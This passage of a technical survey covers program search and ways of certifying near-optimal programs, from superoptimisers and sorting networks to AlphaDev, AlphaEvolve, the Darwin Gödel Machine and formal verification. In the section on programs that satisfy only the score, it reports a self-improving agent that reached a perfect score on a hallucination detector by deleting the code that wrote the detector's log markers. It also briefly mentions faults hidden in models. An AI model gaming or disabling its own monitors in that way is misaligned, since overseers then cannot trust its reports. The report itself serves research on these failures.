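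Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, show how experience can supply some of those bits. They study tasks where a checker can recognise a correct answer, and prove that the greatest possible speed-up from training data satisfies

log(speed-up) = I(h : D)

where I(h : D) is the amount of information that the solution h shares with the data D, measured by program length. If a search needs to find 1,000 bits and the data supply 960 of them, the factor falls from 10^301 to about a trillion. The data can't supply more than their source contains. If a 40-bit program describes the process that generates the data and the tasks, the speed-up is at most 2^40.

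This places the difficulty in finding the program, as do the hardness theorems for program search. The search is still computationally demanding, because extracting the information from the data also takes computation. Schmidhuber's practical versions of Levin search also depend on extra information. *Algorithmic Information Theory* mentions a carefully chosen programming language, training tasks of increasing difficulty and the reuse of subroutines from earlier solutions.

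Recent work on universal agents hasn't removed the constants. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours a variant called reflective AIXI, partly because an algorithm can approximate it more closely the longer it runs, but acknowledges that the agent still assumes unlimited computation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the algorithms that approximate AIXI as still impractical.

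Sunehag gives up universality for a search that finishes. The designer fixes a set of training tasks, each with a check that always ends, and a maximum length for the routine. Each candidate routine runs alternately with an exhaustive search for the answer, so every run ends even if the routine never does. The designer adds up each candidate's steps across all the tasks and keeps the one with the lowest total. The empty routine is among the candidates, so the chosen routine is never slower overall on these tasks than exhaustive search alone.

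Penalizing a routine's length makes a fixed maximum length unnecessary. Suppose exhaustive search needs a million steps for all the tasks, and the designer adds a penalty of 50,000 steps for each bit of the routine. A routine of more than 20 bits can't beat exhaustive search, because its penalty alone exceeds a million steps. That leaves about two million candidates, which a computer running a billion steps a second could test in an hour or two.

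The completed list of totals certifies that the winner is the best routine under that penalty, but only for the training tasks. Sunehag notes that a routine that saves work on those tasks may save none on others.

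## Experiments in searching for better programs

The universal methods are too slow to run, but since the 1980s people have searched smaller program spaces on real machines. A computer can try every program of up to about a dozen instructions, in order of length. The first program that works is certified as the shortest, because every shorter one has failed. Searching longer programs requires sampling or educated guesses. Searches of this second kind have produced large gains, but they don't show how much better the best program would be than the one they found.

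### Trying every short program

In 1987 Massalin, in *Superoptimizer*, described a tool that takes a piece of machine code and looks for the shortest program that does the same job. It tries every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on. One test was a function that returns 1, 0 or −1 according to the sign of a number x. A compiler produced nine instructions for it on a Motorola 68020 processor, and Massalin thought a clever programmer could manage six. The superoptimiser found four:

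1. Double x. This moves the sign bit into the carry flag, a single bit that the processor uses in arithmetic.
2. Subtract a second register from itself, and subtract the carry too. The result is −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the doubled x. This sets the carry unless x was zero.
4. Double the second register and add the carry. This gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative x, 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive x.

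Massalin's first version compared programs exactly, using logical formulas. It checked about 40 programs a second and could handle programs of at most three instructions. The later version ran each candidate on a few inputs, which raised the rate to 50,000 a second and let the search reach programs of 12 instructions after several hours. For the sign function, the inputs were −1,000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from −1,024 to 1,024. Massalin checked the programs that passed by hand and had not yet found an incorrect one.

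Although these tests can let a wrong program through, they can't reject a right one, so the claim that no shorter program works doesn't depend on how thorough the tests are. The claim does depend on the choice of instructions. Massalin usually searched only part of the processor's instruction set, and on another processor, the Intel 8086, three instructions are enough for the sign function.

### Sorting networks

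A sorting network is a program made only of comparators, each of which looks at two fixed positions in a list and swaps the entries if they are out of order. Comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again sorts any list of three. For example, [3, 2, 1] becomes [2, 3, 1], then [2, 1, 3], then [1, 2, 3].

In 1964, Robert Floyd found a network of 25 comparators that sorts nine inputs. Nobody knew whether 24 would be enough until Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues proved by computer that they would not, in *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)* (2014). Each comparator can be placed on any of 36 pairs of inputs, so there are 36^24 networks to exclude, or about 2.2 × 10^37.

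A network that sorts all 512 lists of nine 0s and 1s sorts every list of nine values, so the search only has to consider those 512. After a few comparators, some of the lists have become identical, so fewer distinct lists remain to be sorted. Suppose two unfinished networks A and B have the same number of comparators and, once the positions are relabelled, every list that A leaves is also one that B leaves. Any way of completing B then gives a way of completing A, so the search can drop B. The search took a little over a week on a cluster running 288 threads to reach 14 comparators, where 914,444 unfinished networks remained. A solver for logical formulas then eliminated all of them in less than 12 hours.

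The result for ten inputs followed almost immediately. An older theorem shows that sorting ten inputs takes at least four more comparators than sorting nine, and a 29-comparator network for ten inputs had been known since 1969.

The program also logged its reason for dropping each network. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2015) used this 27-gigabyte log as a certificate in *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof*. They had already written a checker and proved it correct in Coq, but estimated that it would take 20 years to process the log. Sorting the entries into the order the checker needed them, along with other improvements, cut this to about a week.

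Harder (2020) showed in *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* that a sorting network needs 35 comparators for 11 inputs and 39 for 12, using stronger mathematics to exclude more cases at once. A formally verified program checked the certificate for 11 inputs.

| Inputs | Fewest comparators | Search time | Steps in certificate | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
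| 5 | 9 | Under 0.1 s | 24 | Under 1 s |
| 7 | 16 | Under 0.1 s | 212 | Under 1 s |
| 9 | 25 | 0.5 s | 11,934 | 3.1 s |
| 11 | 35 | 4 h 51 min | 12,659,079 | 34 min |

The search for nine inputs once took a cluster more than a week and now takes half a second on one processor. A better argument can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed to certify an optimum. But the certificate grows about 9-fold from five to seven inputs, 56-fold from seven to nine and 1,000-fold from nine to 11. Harder cautions that four cases can't support a prediction, but the growth is consistent with a double exponential or faster.

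Harder also observes that every newly certified minimum has matched the smallest network already known. Floyd's network was not proved optimal until 50 years after he found it. Researchers are still finding better networks for larger sizes. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) lowered the record for 27 and 28 inputs from 14 parallel layers to 13.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that chose to work on sorting networks with 31 inputs in October 2026. The smallest known network had 180 comparators and came from removing one wire from a standard 32-input construction. The best proven lower bound was 141. The agent fixed the first 60 comparators and searched for 119 more that would complete the network, for a total one below the record. The network that its checker confirmed has 180 comparators, which matches the record but could still be up to 39 above the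 minimum.

Deciding whether a network sorts every input is coNP-complete, yet the agent's checker tried all 2^31 lists of 0s and 1s in 8 to 15 seconds. At the same rate, checking a network with 64 inputs would take a few thousand years.

### The shortest program for sorting three numbers

Sorting routines for long lists call short routines that sort three to five numbers, so saving a single instruction in these can matter. Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, a neural network that builds programs one instruction at a time, found a 17-instruction program for sorting three numbers, one instruction shorter than the best human version. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues reported this in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), along with a proof that no shorter program exists. The search for the proof covered roughly 10^32 programs and took more than three days, even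 with shortcuts. The researchers considered the same search infeasible for four numbers.

The following month, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented programs with 14 and 15 instructions. The first uses a loop, so it can run the same instructions several times. The second has no loops or jumps. It compares each pair of numbers, combines the three results into an index, and uses a 24-byte table to look up where each number belongs. The instruction count doesn't include the table.

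The exhaustive search probably covered fewer instructions than the claim did. AlphaDev used a subset of the processor's instructions, and Neri's programs use instructions outside it. The lower bound can therefore hold for that subset but not for the full processor.

Neri also wrote an ordinary program that compiles to 18 instructions. In six timing comparisons, AlphaDev's 17-instruction program took between 6% and 29% longer to run than Neri's. Proving that a program has the fewest possible instructions therefore does not prove that it is the fastest, even for programs this small.

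Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, specified a machine with four kinds of instruction and one spare register. They didn't count the instructions that load and store the numbers.

| Numbers to sort | Possible programs of the shortest length | Shortest length | Time to find one | Time to prove nothing shorter works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^20 | 11 | 0.1 s | 17 s |
| 4 | 10^40 | 20 | 2.4 s | Two weeks |
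| 5 | 10^71 | About 33, unproven | 11 min | – |

With loads and stores included, the lengths for three and four numbers are 17 and 28, the same as AlphaDev's. AlphaDev's four-number program was therefore as short as possible on this machine, but proving this took two more weeks of computing. On the same kind of problem, certifying that a program was as short as possible took about 500,000 times as long as finding it.

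The fast searches discard unfinished programs that have made less progress than others of similar length. This usually keeps some optimal programs but could remove all of them, so the proof for four numbers could not use this method. For three numbers, a complete search is feasible and lists all 5,602 shortest programs. A designer can then time each one and pick the fastest.

### Sampling longer programs

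Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up complete search in order to handle longer programs. Their system, STOKE, makes small random changes to a program without loops. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives the cost of a rewritten program R, compared with the original T, as

cost(R, T) = ω_e · eq(R, T) + ω_p · perf(R)

Here eq measures how much R's outputs differ from T's, perf estimates R's running time, and the two weights set their relative importance. STOKE accepts any change that lowers the cost and sometimes accepts one that raises it, though less often when the increase is large. Wrong outputs add to the cost but don't rule a program out, so the search can pass through incorrect programs on its way to a fast, correct one.

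Starting from unoptimised code, STOKE produced code that matched or beat the output of the gcc compiler at its highest settings, and in some cases beat experts' handwritten code. It offers no lower bound, so nobody can tell from its output whether further improvement is possible.

Failure is just as hard to interpret. When Ullrich and Hack used STOKE to search for a program that sorts three numbers, it found no correct program from scratch. When they started it from a working program, it still didn't reach the known minimum. Mankowitz and colleagues, however, adapted the same method to sorting, started it near a good solution, and matched AlphaDev on three, four and five numbers with less computation. The outcome depended heavily on the starting point and tuning.

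AlphaDev did better on programs that need branches. It shortened a routine that sorts up to five numbers from 115 instructions to 63. It examined at most 12 million programs, while the random search examined as many as 31 trillion. Its routines were added to a standard C++ library, where they made sorting five numbers up to 70% faster and sorting lists of more than 250,000 elements about 1.7% faster.

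These gains don't contradict the hardness theorems, because AlphaDev and STOKE only had to find better programs for a few tasks. Their success is evidence that many useful cases are easier than the worst ones, at least when an improvement is acceptable even if the optimum is unknown.

Search still takes a lot of computation, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) notes that superoptimisers still mostly work on fixed fragments of code. *EPSO* (2025) searches in advance and extracts rules for replacing one short code sequence with a better one. It can then apply those rules quickly wherever they fit, so many programs benefit from the same search.

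### Language models that propose changes

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, searches much longer programs. It keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to modify some of the better ones (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). An evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. AlphaEvolve cannot try every possible program, because there are 10^2000 ways to write 1,000 characters using 100 symbols.

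Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had set new records on about a fifth of more than 50 mathematical problems. The system also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs.

Applied repeatedly to larger matrices, the new method has an exponent of about 2.79, compared with 2.81 for Strassen's. OpenAI proved in 2026 that the best possible exponent is 9/4. Comparing the new method with that limit is somewhat unfair to AlphaEvolve, which was minimising multiplications at one small size, but its search could not have revealed how far below 2.79 the exponent can go.

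*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports setting ten new records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known ways of packing circles, at a total cost of $28. The system is a single script that calls a language model once per round. An independent verifier checks that the packings are valid, but not whether better ones exist. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

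Repeated failure to beat a record doesn't show that the record is optimal. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, found a large set of points with no three in a line, known as a cap set. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) notes that only 4 of 140 runs found it. At that rate, someone who made ten runs would have a 75% chance of missing the set, and would need about 100 runs for a 95% chance of finding it.

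### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so their Darwin Gödel Machine tests the changes on programming tasks instead.

The search starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's. Keeping weaker agents lets the search return to an idea that raises scores only after several more changes.

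After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model never changed, so the whole gain came from the code around it. However, Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made the first agent simple, which left plenty of room for improvement. Results were worse in a version without the archive and in another where the agent making the changes never improved.

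The best possible agent for that language model might score 51% or 95%. The only upper limit available is 100%, which applies to every agent and so doesn't help us judge this one.

Tests also give weaker grounds for accepting a change than a proof does. New agents first try ten tasks, and the more promising ones then try more. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks will solve three or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time, so a small sample can hide a real improvement or suggest a false one. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that is better at programming tasks will be better at improving itself, which a Gödel machine would have to prove for each change.

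Later systems relax some of the limits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for running the archive and choosing parents are fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that generates the changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. Neither system restores the original Gödel machine's requirement that a change be proved beneficial before it is made.

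### Programs that satisfy only the score

A search that scores programs on incomplete tests can favour programs that don't work. Ullrich and Hack saw this when they tried to speed up the search for a program that sorts four numbers. One of their solvers couldn't find a program that handled all 24 possible orderings. When they required only some of the orderings, it produced a program in 23 minutes, but that program and all the others it produced before time ran out were wrong.

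Massalin's incomplete tests caused no such trouble, perhaps because few four-instruction programs could work on 2,000 numbers and fail on the rest. In the sorting experiment, a program could pass the tests while ignoring the untested orderings, so incorrect programs were much easier to find than correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues also used their system to try to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. The score came from a detector that relied on markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, which disabled the detector without fixing the false reporting.

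When the tests cover every case, as they do for a program that sorts four items and has been tested on all 24 orderings, a search can't return a program that passes the tests but fails on other inputs. Most tasks can't be tested this completely. AlphaDev also produced a routine for decoding numbers in a common data format. It was about three times as fast as the human version, and AlphaDev scored its correctness on 80 sample inputs. Those samples cover common uses but don't show how the routine handles unusual data.

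Writing a score that captures the real goal can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. They spent months discovering constraints they had left unstated and adjusting the score until the system produced valid solutions.

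## Properties that can be certified in place of optimality

An optimal program is attractive because no other program for the same machine would do better. When nobody can prove that a program is optimal, a designer can look for a weaker property that is practical to check. Five such properties appear below. How much of the appeal of optimality each one keeps depends on whether a program could be certified as having it even if another program for the same machine would score far higher.

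| Certified property | What the check costs | What a much better program could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The program is within a known gap of an upper limit | Measuring the program and solving an easier problem | Improve by at most the gap |
| The program is nearly the best in a class | Running the whole class on sampled cases | Score far higher, if it is outside the class |
| No efficient strategy can exploit the agent forever | One proof about the agent's design | Score far higher for any finite time |
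| The program obeys a specification | Checking a proof, which may be very hard to find | Do better at anything the specification leaves out |
| Each accepted answer is correct | Checking every answer | Answer sooner, or answer more often |

### An upper limit from an easier problem

A designer can limit how far a program falls short without looking at any rival. The method is to change the problem in a way that can only help the agent, then work out the best possible value in the changed version, which researchers call a relaxation. No program can exceed that value in the real problem, so

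V(l) ≤ V(l_opt) ≤ V_relaxed

and the best program beats l by at most V_relaxed − V(l).

For example, a delivery robot earns 30 points per trip, minus one for each minute the trip takes. The southern bridge is always open, and that route takes 14 minutes. The northern bridge is closed half the time. The northern route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 20 if it is closed, because the robot has to turn back. The robot finds out whether the northern bridge is open only when it gets there, but in the relaxation it knows before it leaves.

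| Plan | Northern bridge open | Northern bridge closed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go south | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Try north first | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Know in advance (relaxation) | 20 | 16 | 18 |

A program that always goes south is worth 16, and no program can be worth more than 18, so the designer can certify that this program is within 2 points of the best. The program is in fact optimal, but the designer can't prove this from the bound of 18, which comes from a relaxation that gives the robot information no real program has.

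Penalizing the robot for using that information gives a tighter upper limit. Suppose the northern route scores 5 points less when the bridge is open and 5 points more when it is closed. For a robot that can't tell whether the bridge is open, these changes average out to zero, so the real programs keep their values. But a robot that knows in advance now gets 15 points from the northern route either way, so it always goes south and gets 16. The upper limit falls to 16, which proves that always going south is optimal.

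David Brown, James Smith and Peng Sun showed in 2010 that, in problems with a fixed number of steps, suitable charges can always close the gap. But the ideal charges depend on the value of every later decision, so computing them amounts to solving the original problem. In practice, a designer uses approximate charges and accepts a gap.

These relaxations also let the robot compute for any length of time without penalty. If every program on the real machine needed a minute to plan a trip, none could earn more than 15 points, and the gap would never fall below 1. In chess, the obvious upper limit is winning every game. If the best program for the 8-megabyte computer scored 70% against grandmasters, its certified gap would still be 30 percentage points. Closing that gap would require a proof that no program can calculate fast enough to do better, and few lower bounds of that kind exist.

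A small gap between a program's performance and the upper limit rules out a much better program, and that assurance is the main reason for wanting optimality. A large gap is harder to interpret, because the program may be poor or the upper limit may be too high.

### Nearly the best rules, learned from examples

If the candidates come from a limited class, a designer can run them on sampled cases and use statistics to certify that the chosen one is nearly the best. Russell and Subramanian prove a result of this kind for their machine that runs decision rules in order. Here the designer isn't given the rules or their qualities. For each possible run time, a learning algorithm uses a set of training episodes to produce one rule and estimate its quality.

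The theorem assumes nothing about the environment's best possible rule. It does require a language of rules in which an algorithm can reliably find one that is almost as good as any other in the language. With probability at least 1 − δ, each learned rule must be within ε of the best rule with the same run time. With probability at least 1 − δ_q, each estimated quality must be within ε_q of the true one. The designer then uses the estimates to build the list that looks best. The resulting program l satisfies

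V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in the optimal program.

The proof replaces each rule in the optimal program with the learned rule that has the same run time. The value of a list is a weighted average of its rules' qualities, so this lowers the value by at most ε. Each list's estimated value can be off by up to ε_q in either direction, so the designer may choose a list that is worse than the new one by up to 2ε_q. With ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, the total loss is at most 0.04. If m is 5 and both failure probabilities are 0.001, the theorem gives more than 99% confidence in this bound.

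That confidence seems slightly too high. The designer chooses among all the learned rules, so a large overestimate of any rule could mislead the choice, even if that rule is not in the optimal program. With 40 rules, the chance of at least one wrong quality estimate could be as high as 4%, compared with 0.5% for five rules. A somewhat larger sample would make up the difference.

### Enough data, but too many programs

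Learning even one good rule can take an impossible amount of computation, although it needs surprisingly little data. Suppose the candidates are all 2^100 programs of 100 bits, and each episode gives a score between 0 and 1. The designer wants every program's estimated average to be within 0.05 of the true one, with 99% confidence. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient number of episodes:

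N = ln(2 · 2^100 / 0.01) / (2 · 0.05²) ≈ 15,000

Every program can be tested on the same 15,000 episodes if the designer can replay them with the same chance events. The program with the highest estimate is then within 0.1 of the best.

Each extra bit of program length adds only about 139 episodes to the number needed, but it doubles the number of programs to run. Although 15,000 episodes of data would fit on an ordinary computer, running 2^100 programs on all of them would take 600 trillion years at a trillion runs a second.

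A designer can instead test a random sample of programs. A sample of 459 has a 99% chance of including at least one from the best 1% of the class. But in a class of 2^100 programs, the best 1% contains about 10^28 programs, and if only one in a trillion programs in the class does anything useful, nearly all of the best 1% are useless.

### Guarantees for tuning a solver

The statistical approach works when there are hundreds of candidates. Programs that solve satisfiability problems, for example, have many adjustable settings, and the best combination depends on where the problems come from. Finding that combination is called algorithm configuration. In 2017 Robert Kleinberg, Kevin Leyton-Brown and Brendan Lucier introduced Structured Procrastination, a method guaranteed to find a nearly optimal configuration within a bounded time.

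Rare but very long runs make such guarantees difficult. *LeapsAndBounds* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2018) gives the example of a solver that takes b seconds with probability 1/b and otherwise finishes at once. Its average is one second whatever b is, but a tester has to see one of the long runs to learn this, which takes b seconds. Since b could be any size, no fixed amount of testing time is enough for every such solver.

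The guarantee therefore ignores some of the slowest runs. Let OPT be the average running time of the best configuration. A configuration is (ε, δ)-optimal if there is a time limit τ for which

- its average running time, with every run cut off at τ, is at most (1 + ε) · OPT;
- at most a fraction δ of its runs take longer than τ.

Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that, for n configurations, every method needs time at least proportional to OPT · n/(ε²δ) in the worst case. Structured Procrastination comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound.

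LeapsAndBounds comes slightly closer. It starts with a low guess for OPT and gives every configuration a total time budget based on that guess. If they all use up their budgets, it raises the guess and tries again. Weisz and colleagues compared the two methods on 972 configurations of the solver minisat, using recorded running times for about 20,000 problems. With ε and δ both set to 0.2, LeapsAndBounds needed 934 days of processor time and Structured Procrastination needed 1,850. Both chose the same configuration, which was the fastest of the 972 once the slowest fifth of runs was set aside. Recording all the running times had taken 83 processor-years, so getting the guarantee took far less processor time than measuring everything.

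Kleinberg, Lucier and colleagues acknowledge in *Procrastinating with Confidence* (2019) that the 2017 method is often impractical because it measures even hopeless configurations precisely. At each step, their new version runs the configuration with the lowest plausible runtime, given the results so far. A user can stop it at any time, and the guarantee improves the longer it runs.

An (ε, δ)-optimal configuration can still be a poor choice. Suppose one configuration solves four-fifths of the problems in one second each and never finishes the rest, while the best one solves every problem in ten seconds. If runs are cut off at τ = 10 seconds, the first averages 2.8 seconds and exceeds the limit in exactly a fifth of its runs. It is therefore (0.2, 0.2)-optimal, although it leaves a fifth of the problems unsolved.

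*Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2023) replaces average running time with a utility that depends on when the answer arrives. This is closer to bounded optimality, which also takes a program's delays into account. Once a late answer is worth almost nothing, the tester can ignore how much longer a run would take. Given enough time, the method returns a configuration whose utility is within ε of the best, with whatever confidence the user chooses.

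All these guarantees rule out a much better program only within the tested class. The 972 configurations are versions of one solver, and a solver that nobody has written could be much faster than all of them.

### Beliefs that no fast trader can exploit

Another approach is to require that no fast strategy can profit from the agent's mistakes forever. This covers every efficient rival without a separate comparison for each. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this requirement to beliefs about mathematics.

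In Garrabrant and colleagues' framework, a reasoner assigns a probability to every mathematical statement each day. This probability is also the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Traders are polynomial-time programs that buy and sell at these prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard, but theirs is extremely slow because it simulates a market in which every polynomial-time trader takes part.

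The requirement forces the reasoner to learn patterns. Suppose a fast program generates an endless list of theorems, and the reasoner keeps pricing them at 60 cents. A trader could buy a share in each and collect a dollar whenever a proof appeared. The prices must therefore approach a dollar, and this can happen long before the proofs are found.

In the lamp game, an agent is optimal exactly when the program P inside it never halts. Suppose a fast program generates a list of such agents, and for each one the axioms prove that P never halts. On day n, a logical inductor assigns the nth agent a probability of being optimal that approaches 1 as n grows. If P never halts but the axioms can't prove it, the probability stays below 1 forever. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer version of the paper, proves that even then, the inductor's probability that the nth agent's P halts within any given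 computable number of steps approaches 0. Its probability that the nth agent will make no mistake for a million seconds, or for 2^n seconds, therefore approaches 1.

These results are consistent with undecidability, because the inductor can be wrong about any finite number of agents and its output never shows when its probabilities have become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to think about, and that they have only poor bounds on how quickly its beliefs improve. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

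### Decisions that answer every promising rival

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the approach to decisions. Their agent faces a series of choices and estimates its reward each time. Its rivals are hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
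- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and the hypothesis falls short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

One of their examples is a choice between a certain 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if some very remote binary digit of π is 1. A perfectly rational agent would calculate the digit, which may be impossible in practice. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 0.6 if no fast program can predict such digits better than chance. A hypothesis that recommends the certain option and predicts a reward of 0.6 is always right, so the agent can't keep estimating its reward at less than 0.6. Its average reward must then also be at least 0.6, and the bet pays only 0.5 on average.

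Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses before every choice. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Hypotheses that bid too much run out of money. Each one also gets a small allowance, so a good hypothesis can recover from early bad luck.

The agent needs slightly more time than its rivals. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the rivals run in time O(g(t)), where t is the round number, no agent limited to O(g(t)) can meet the conditions, except in trivial cases. The agent therefore can't be one of the programs it is compared with, unlike a bounded-optimal program.

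They say that bounded-optimal agents are hard to design in general, whereas their own construction works for any sequence of decisions but guarantees reasonable behaviour only in the limit. They do not try to say how best to use ten hours on a particular computer, and they hold that no theory could do so for every problem.

An agent could choose at random for the first 10^100 rounds and still meet both conditions if it chose well afterwards, so another program could do much better over any period that matters to a designer. The conditions also concern only the reward in the current round, so an agent that gave up a little now to earn much more later could do better even in the long run. Low regret, which means earning almost as much on average as the best polynomial-time policy, is a more familiar standard, but no deterministic agent can guarantee it when rewards depend on predictions of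 its own choices.

### Obeying a specification

For some programs, avoiding bad behaviour matters more than getting the best result. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code, a way to certify that a program avoids specified bad behaviour. The program's producer attaches a proof that it follows certain rules, such as never reading another program's memory. The user's computer checks the proof before running the program.

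Finding the proof may be difficult, but checking it is quick and mechanical, and the user doesn't have to trust the producer. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the check either fails or shows that the altered program still follows the rules.

Verification tools now exist for several languages, including Rust (Verus), Python (Nagini), and Dafny, which was designed for verification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that training language models with feedback from such tools is still new and little studied. In its method, an audit of the submitted code takes precedence over the verifier's verdict. One reason for caution is that a program can satisfy a badly written specification without doing what was intended. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an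 empty list passes.

Neural networks are harder to verify than ordinary programs, because nobody writes them with a proof in mind. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved that checking simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. Each unit in such a network outputs max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. These units can imitate logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

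a OR b OR c = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

and NOT a is 1 − a. A network can therefore test whether its inputs satisfy a formula, and deciding whether its output can ever reach a certain value solves the satisfiability problem. This is the difficulty that arose with the delivery cart's braking circuit.

Many verifiers for larger networks use relaxations, which replace each unit with a simpler range of possible outputs that includes the true one. If even the relaxed network can't break a rule, the real one can't either. If the relaxed network can break it, the result is inconclusive. Another approach uses knowledge of how a network works internally to prove how well it performs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes work of this kind by Jason Gross and colleagues as giving stronger guarantees than its own method, but not yet scaling to comparable problems and models.

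### Guaranteed safe AI and the problem of describing the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to apply verification to AI systems that act in the world. Their co-authors include Stuart Russell, who helped to develop bounded optimality. A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, comes with an assurance that depends on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
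- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

They argue that testing alone isn't enough. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Testers can also miss a fault that an attacker later finds, and someone could hide a fault in a model so that finding it is as hard as breaking a cryptographic code.

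The main objection is that nobody can describe the world well enough. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model, not the physical world, and that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model accurately, such as the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, and world models that err on the side of overestimating what could happen.

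How useful a proof is depends largely on the setting. An engineer can describe a delivery cart's speed, brakes and track accurately enough for a proof about stopping distances to be useful. A general assistant that talks to millions of people can affect the world in far more ways, and a proof gives no protection against the effects it leaves out.

A more cautious world model also limits what the program can do, because the more possibilities the model allows for, the more actions the verifier has to reject. A cart that never moves satisfies the rule "never hit anyone" in every world model. The designer can add a minimum performance to the specification, but meeting it doesn't show how much better another program could do. The cart would keep its certificate even if a rival delivered a hundred times as many parcels just as safely. Certifying compliance therefore doesn't provide the assurance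 that makes optimality desirable, although for a dangerous machine compliance may be more important.

### Checking each answer

Sometimes a user can check a program's answers without knowing anything about the program. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to do this for matrix multiplication. To check whether an n × n matrix C is the product of A and B, the user picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds with a new r each time.

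For n = 10,000, those 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method. For large enough n, checking the product takes fewer operations than computing it by any method that uses only arithmetic. OpenAI's AI proved in 2026 that the exponent for such methods is 9/4, while the exponent for checking is 2.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train neural networks to give a proof with each answer. Their test task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the proof is the pair of numbers 4 and −5, because

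4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

The checker confirms this sum and that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18. A wrong answer cannot have a proof of this kind.

Amit and colleagues trained a small network with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
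|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then practice with the checker | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

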